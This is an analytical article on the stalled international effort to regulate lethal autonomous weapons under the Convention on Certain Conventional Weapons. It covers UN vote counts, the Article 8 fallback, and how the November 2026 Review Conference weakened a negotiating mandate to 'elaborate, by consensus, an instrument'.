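The best reason to keep negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was that Russia, the United States and China all take part in it. All three remain outside the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, and no nuclear-armed state took part in the nuclear ban talks. A treaty on autonomous weapons written without the countries most able to build them might bind only states that had no plans to use them.

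Human Rights Watch replied that such treaties still have practical effects. By 2022, members of the Mine Ban Treaty had destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines, and the number of new victims each year had fallen significantly. Parties to the cluster munitions convention had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stockpiles, and there were no reports of any of them using the weapons since the convention's adoption. Many of the 47 countries that had stocks but had not joined were also phasing them out. Human Rights Watch attributed this to stigma, arguing that countries outside a treaty find a weapon harder to use once enough states treat it as unacceptable.

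The evidence is good for states that joined but weaker for those that did not, since armies also retire old weapons for other reasons. Stigma may work less well on autonomous weapons. A landmine is easy to identify, but an observer may be unable to tell whether a drone chose its own target or a distant operator did. Members may also leave a treaty if a dangerous neighbour is not bound by it. Le Poidevin noted that several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

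The major powers have sometimes accepted new rules under the CCW. Its parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in war, which UNODA presents as an example of a pre-emptive ban. They added a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, after two years of expert work. But the conference that banned blinding lasers also failed to ban landmines, which armies had in large numbers and wanted to keep, and autonomous weapons increasingly look like landmines in this respect.

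A treaty without the major powers would therefore be useful mainly for its effect on the many other states that might otherwise buy these weapons, and on the companies that would sell to them. At least at first, it would do little to limit the arsenals that worry campaigners most.

### Counting the supporters

Supporters of a treaty can cite 163, 130 or 76 states, depending on what they count. The figure of 163 comes from the General Assembly, which has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Each resolution goes first to the First Committee and then to the full Assembly.

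| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | General Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 for |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

The 2024 figures are from Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and the final vote of 2025 from the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This was presumably the committee vote, since the full Assembly usually votes in December.

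Small changes in the number of yes votes mean little. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains that the number rose by five between the two votes of 2024 because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada were recorded as voting yes in the second. The doubling of no votes, from three in 2024 to six in 2025, matters more.

These votes are also weak evidence that states would accept a treaty. From 2023 to 2025, states voted to collect opinions, hold consultations and encourage the GGE to finish its work, all of which a government can support without wanting binding rules. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called that year's text "a modest approach" and regretted that states had not used it to launch negotiations.

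The coalition's figure of 130 covers countries that have at some point expressed support for a legally binding instrument. The smallest number, 42, is the most useful because it counts states that said they were ready to negotiate on a particular text. In a statement read out by Brazil in September 2025, 42 countries, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Thirty-nine were parties to the CCW and three were observers. The United Kingdom did not join, although it has repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum.

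Four more states signed up that November. By August 2026 the number of supporting states had passed 70, including 66 CCW parties. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties. The running tally comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), published by Automated Decision Research. Automated Decision Research is a project of Stop Killer Robots, so the campaign is counting its own supporters.

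In September 2025, there was still time to negotiate a treaty by the 2026 deadline at the pace of the cluster munitions talks, but fewer than a third of the CCW's parties had said they were ready to negotiate. A majority said so only when it was too late to meet the deadline.

### What Article 8 can and cannot do

A majority matters because of Article 8, the coalition's fallback if consensus failed. Once a party has proposed a protocol, the article requires the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference "promptly" if a majority of the parties, and at least 18, tell him they agree (ICRC, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2005).

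The minimum of 18 mattered only when the convention had few members. A majority of its 128 parties is 65. If all 70 parties that favoured negotiations in September 2026 agreed to the request, it would pass with five to spare, and Russia and the United States could not stop it. On this reading, which the coalition shares, a party that never replies counts the same as one that refuses.

Article 8 allows states to start negotiations despite a veto, but a veto may still block the resulting protocol at the end of the conference. Under the article, states adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", but the treaty does not define that manner or set a voting rule. Objectors would surely argue that it means consensus, in line with CCW practice. Supporters could argue that the conference may set its own rules and allow a two-thirds vote, as the landmine negotiators did, but they would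 have to win that argument before they could be sure of adopting anything.

A protocol takes effect six months after 20 states accept it and binds only the states that do, so in principle the United States could let others adopt one and stay out. But if Human Rights Watch is right about stigma, it would hurt even states that stay out, which gives a military power a reason to block a protocol it never intends to join.

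The 70 parties had not promised to support an Article 8 request. The statement of September 2025 expressed readiness to "move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW" and invited all the other parties to support that goal, but it did not specify that the instrument had to be legally binding. A government could sign it in the hope of a consensus decision that included the United States and Russia. Under an Article 8 request, each government would have to agree in writing to a conference on a binding protocol, probably over the objections of the United States. That would be much harder to accept for the 14 NATO members among the original signatories, and for any state that stayed in the CCW because the major powers were there. If six of the 70 refused or failed to answer, and no other parties replaced them, the request would fail.

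## How the November 2026 conference ended

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November without a negotiating mandate. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons over the next two years. A majority had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol but gave up that aim on the last night to keep the support of Russia and the United States. Both countries had already weakened the text that supporters hoped to negotiate from.

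### The experts' final report

In den Bosch presented the GGE's final report to a preparatory meeting in September, a week after the group adopted it. He gave the adoption date as Friday 4 September, while The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that states reached agreement overnight. His summary is in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems for the purposes of the CCW and affirms that international humanitarian law applies to them. It requires enough human judgement and control to comply with that law, lists ways to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and covers responsibility and accountability.

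The GGE kept part of the ICRC's proposal to ban unpredictable weapons. According to In den Bosch, the report requires an understanding of a weapon's anticipated effects as the basis for measures to reduce risk, which is weaker than an explicit ban.

Austria's delegate told the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that the text had lost important paragraphs. The delegate did not name the delegations, but the Washington Post reported that American and Russian representatives had removed provisions on ethics and oversight, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The Post cited three people familiar with the talks and documents it had reviewed. The loss of the ethics provisions hurt the campaigners in particular, because their case against machines that target people rests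 on human dignity as well as on compliance with the law.

The GGE also made two cautious recommendations. It asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and to decide by consensus how the group might continue its work. Neither recommendation mentioned negotiations. The Dutch government still welcomed the report as a significant breakthrough. Austria said it fell well below expectations but offered a solid basis for a protocol.

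States were already divided about the next step. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would settle none of the outstanding issues. Russia wanted the GGE to "remain a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United Kingdom asked for a mandate that preserved the consensus, without saying whether it should lead to a treaty. China supported developing rules further within the CCW, on terms acceptable to everyone.

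### Russia blocks the agenda

The conference began with a dispute about who could speak. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that two annual meetings on the CCW's existing protocols, on 12 and 13 November, had ended without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted observer organisations to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted the whole segment to stop if any party complained that an observer had broken these conditions.

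Russia's main target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. But the restrictions would have applied to every observer, including civil society groups. Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU Council presidency, called them "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States and the United Kingdom also objected.

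On 16 November Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It continued to block formal negotiations all week and kept observers out, Stanciuc reported, citing Politico's coverage. The other states instead met informally behind closed doors. They could discuss a mandate there, but adopting a decision would still require consensus.

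### Three proposals

Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand and three EU members (Austria, Belgium and Ireland) made the most ambitious proposal. They wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarised a Guardian report. The ICRC had also asked for binding rules within a year, with support from Guterres and Pope Leo. Magnus Løvold, who covered the conference for the advocacy group Lex International, counted about a dozen states behind the one-year deadline.

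More states backed a slower proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the proposal had a clear majority early in the week. At the midpoint, the Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The United States proposed five more years of talks, limited to optional guidelines. In *U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules*, Imogen Foulkes (2026) of NPR quoted a frustrated delegate who said they were "just kicking the can down the road". The compromise took its two-year period from the majority's proposal, but its legal status was much closer to what the United States wanted.

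### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Løvold followed the draft through the last two days.

| Time | Wording under discussion | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A mandate to write a treaty |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the task and the binding form in dispute |
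| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | Binding, with new rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol" | A binding form only by default |
| Later that night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | No default, but some binding content |
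| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No guarantee of binding content, but bans and limits still required |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No reference to negotiation, bans or limits |

On Thursday, delegations put the main parts of the 2028 proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. The alternative wording, "consider and formulate", came from the GGE's 2023 mandate, so it would have given the experts much the same task again. An "instrument", unlike a protocol, need not be binding.

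The draft's purpose narrowed too. Codifying law means writing down rules that already bind states, while developing it means adding new ones. Many of the limits campaigners want, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, would be new law to governments that consider such weapons legal. By Friday afternoon, the draft would have allowed new rules only "where appropriate", and under the consensus rule any party could have said they were not appropriate. Løvold wrote that nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols.

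Supporters made their largest concession between Friday night and two in the morning, when they gave up an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", which would have included at least some legally binding rules. The later text contained no commitment to binding rules and left the legal status to be decided later.

Russia reportedly also refused this version, objecting to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The second phrase is almost the title of the treaty under which the delegates were meeting, the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Outsiders cannot easily check such a claim, and it lets a negotiator refuse a text without arguing against it.

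The change of verb probably matters less than the removal of the word "protocol". In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted the treaty in 2024. But that committee had been told to write a convention, and the CCW's experts have no such instruction.

Løvold's employer campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account are based on corridor talk. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed the last step in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), saying that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that states had settled on "elaborate".

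### Who resisted a binding mandate?

Every detailed account of the week names Russia as an obstacle, and most add the United States. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by Geo News, listed the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Before the talks began, NPR described the same three as reluctant. A Swissinfo extract in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) singled out the United States among the states that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

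The evidence is thinner for other countries. Stanciuc reported that two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. The British statement in September called for broad support and did not mention a treaty. That is consistent with the diplomats' account but does not prove how British delegates behaved in closed meetings.

Russia and the United States seem to have played different roles. The American proposal for optional guidelines shows that Washington opposed a binding outcome, and Løvold blamed both countries for weakening the draft. The last recorded objections came from Russia, to a text that no longer provided for anything binding. The United States may have been willing to accept that version. Nobody can tell whether it would have blocked a treaty mandate alone, because it never had to while Russia was objecting.

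Some European governments also wanted less than a full treaty. France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, much like the wording that appeared on the last night. Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Both had joined the September 2025 statement in favour of negotiations, but that statement did not commit them to binding rules.

A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. All four belonged to the group that had asked for a treaty within a year. They do not appear to have tried to call a negotiating conference under Article 8, which requires only a majority. They could still request one, since the convention allows this at any time.

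### What states have to do by 2028

Negotiators announced the result at about 4:30 in the morning. A group of government experts will work on the instrument under international humanitarian law and report back in 2028. According to Politico, the decision neither mentions nor rules out a legally binding instrument.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the one from 2023. States then asked the GGE for "a set of elements of an instrument", and they have now asked for the instrument itself. But the new mandate, like the old one, leaves the instrument's legal status open, so the experts could produce a draft protocol, a set of guidelines or a mixture of the two.

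States also left open whether the instrument will prohibit anything. Thöni told AFP that the process should establish which weapons the law can forbid and which it can only regulate, known as the two-tier approach. The adopted phrase does not require this approach, because negotiators deleted "prohibitions and restrictions" about an hour before the end.

A draft finished in 2028 would still not be a treaty, because the CCW's parties would have to adopt it by consensus. The mandate sets a date for the experts to report back but does not oblige states to adopt anything.

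### "Significant achievement" or "watered-down mandate"?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", AP reported. She acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal by the end of the year. AP wrongly described 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, a mistake that several earlier accounts had encouraged.

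The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, welcomed "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". Negotiators told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. A diplomat who attended told AFP that the military powers had put up many obstacles, but that a protocol "remains a possibility" and the new mandate is short.

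Stop Killer Robots called the result "a watered-down mandate" with no clear route to a treaty. Van Rooijen said that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was already in use on the battlefield, and that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

Her warning covers both weapons that fire without human intervention and AI in the targeting cycle. The second category includes programs that suggest targets to a human operator, which a treaty on the first would not necessarily cover. Much of the harm that reporters described that week also came from weapons under some human control. NPR cited a UN finding that drones had caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but described the drones used there and in Ukraine and Gaza as semi-autonomous. Activists quoted by AP said drones that can strike targets independently have appeared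 in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used.

The main argument against delay therefore concerns what will happen during the two years. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, expected the weapons to spread because some, unlike nuclear weapons, are easy to buy or build. She thought the users would probably include criminal groups and individuals.

Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that they had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing and said it lacked the urgency needed to deal with the technology. These critics are right that states postponed the decision on binding rules. Nakamitsu's more hopeful view depends on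 Russia and the United States accepting in 2028 what they refused in 2026, and neither has given any public sign that it will.

The ICRC had warned on 18 November, during the conference, that states must act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. After the decision, it expressed regret and renewed its appeal for a binding treaty. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, does not appear to have responded in his own name. Russia and the United States do not seem to have explained publicly why they accepted the final text.

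### Calls to leave the CCW

Several campaigners now want the negotiations moved elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) was subtitled "We must take the issue elsewhere", and Løvold reached the same conclusion. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the outcome cast doubt on whether the current framework can work.

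The most concrete suggestion came before the conference, from Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross. On 14 November she said she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted legal restrictions in the CCW, and she urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties.

Van Rooijen and the coalition do not appear to have proposed a new forum or date since the conference. In their August briefing, they had said that willing states should go ahead without the others if necessary, which suggests a process like the one Herlofson described. But the new mandate makes it harder to recruit states for such a process, because a government that prefers the CCW can now say that experts are already drafting an instrument there and that a rival process should at least wait for their 2028 report.
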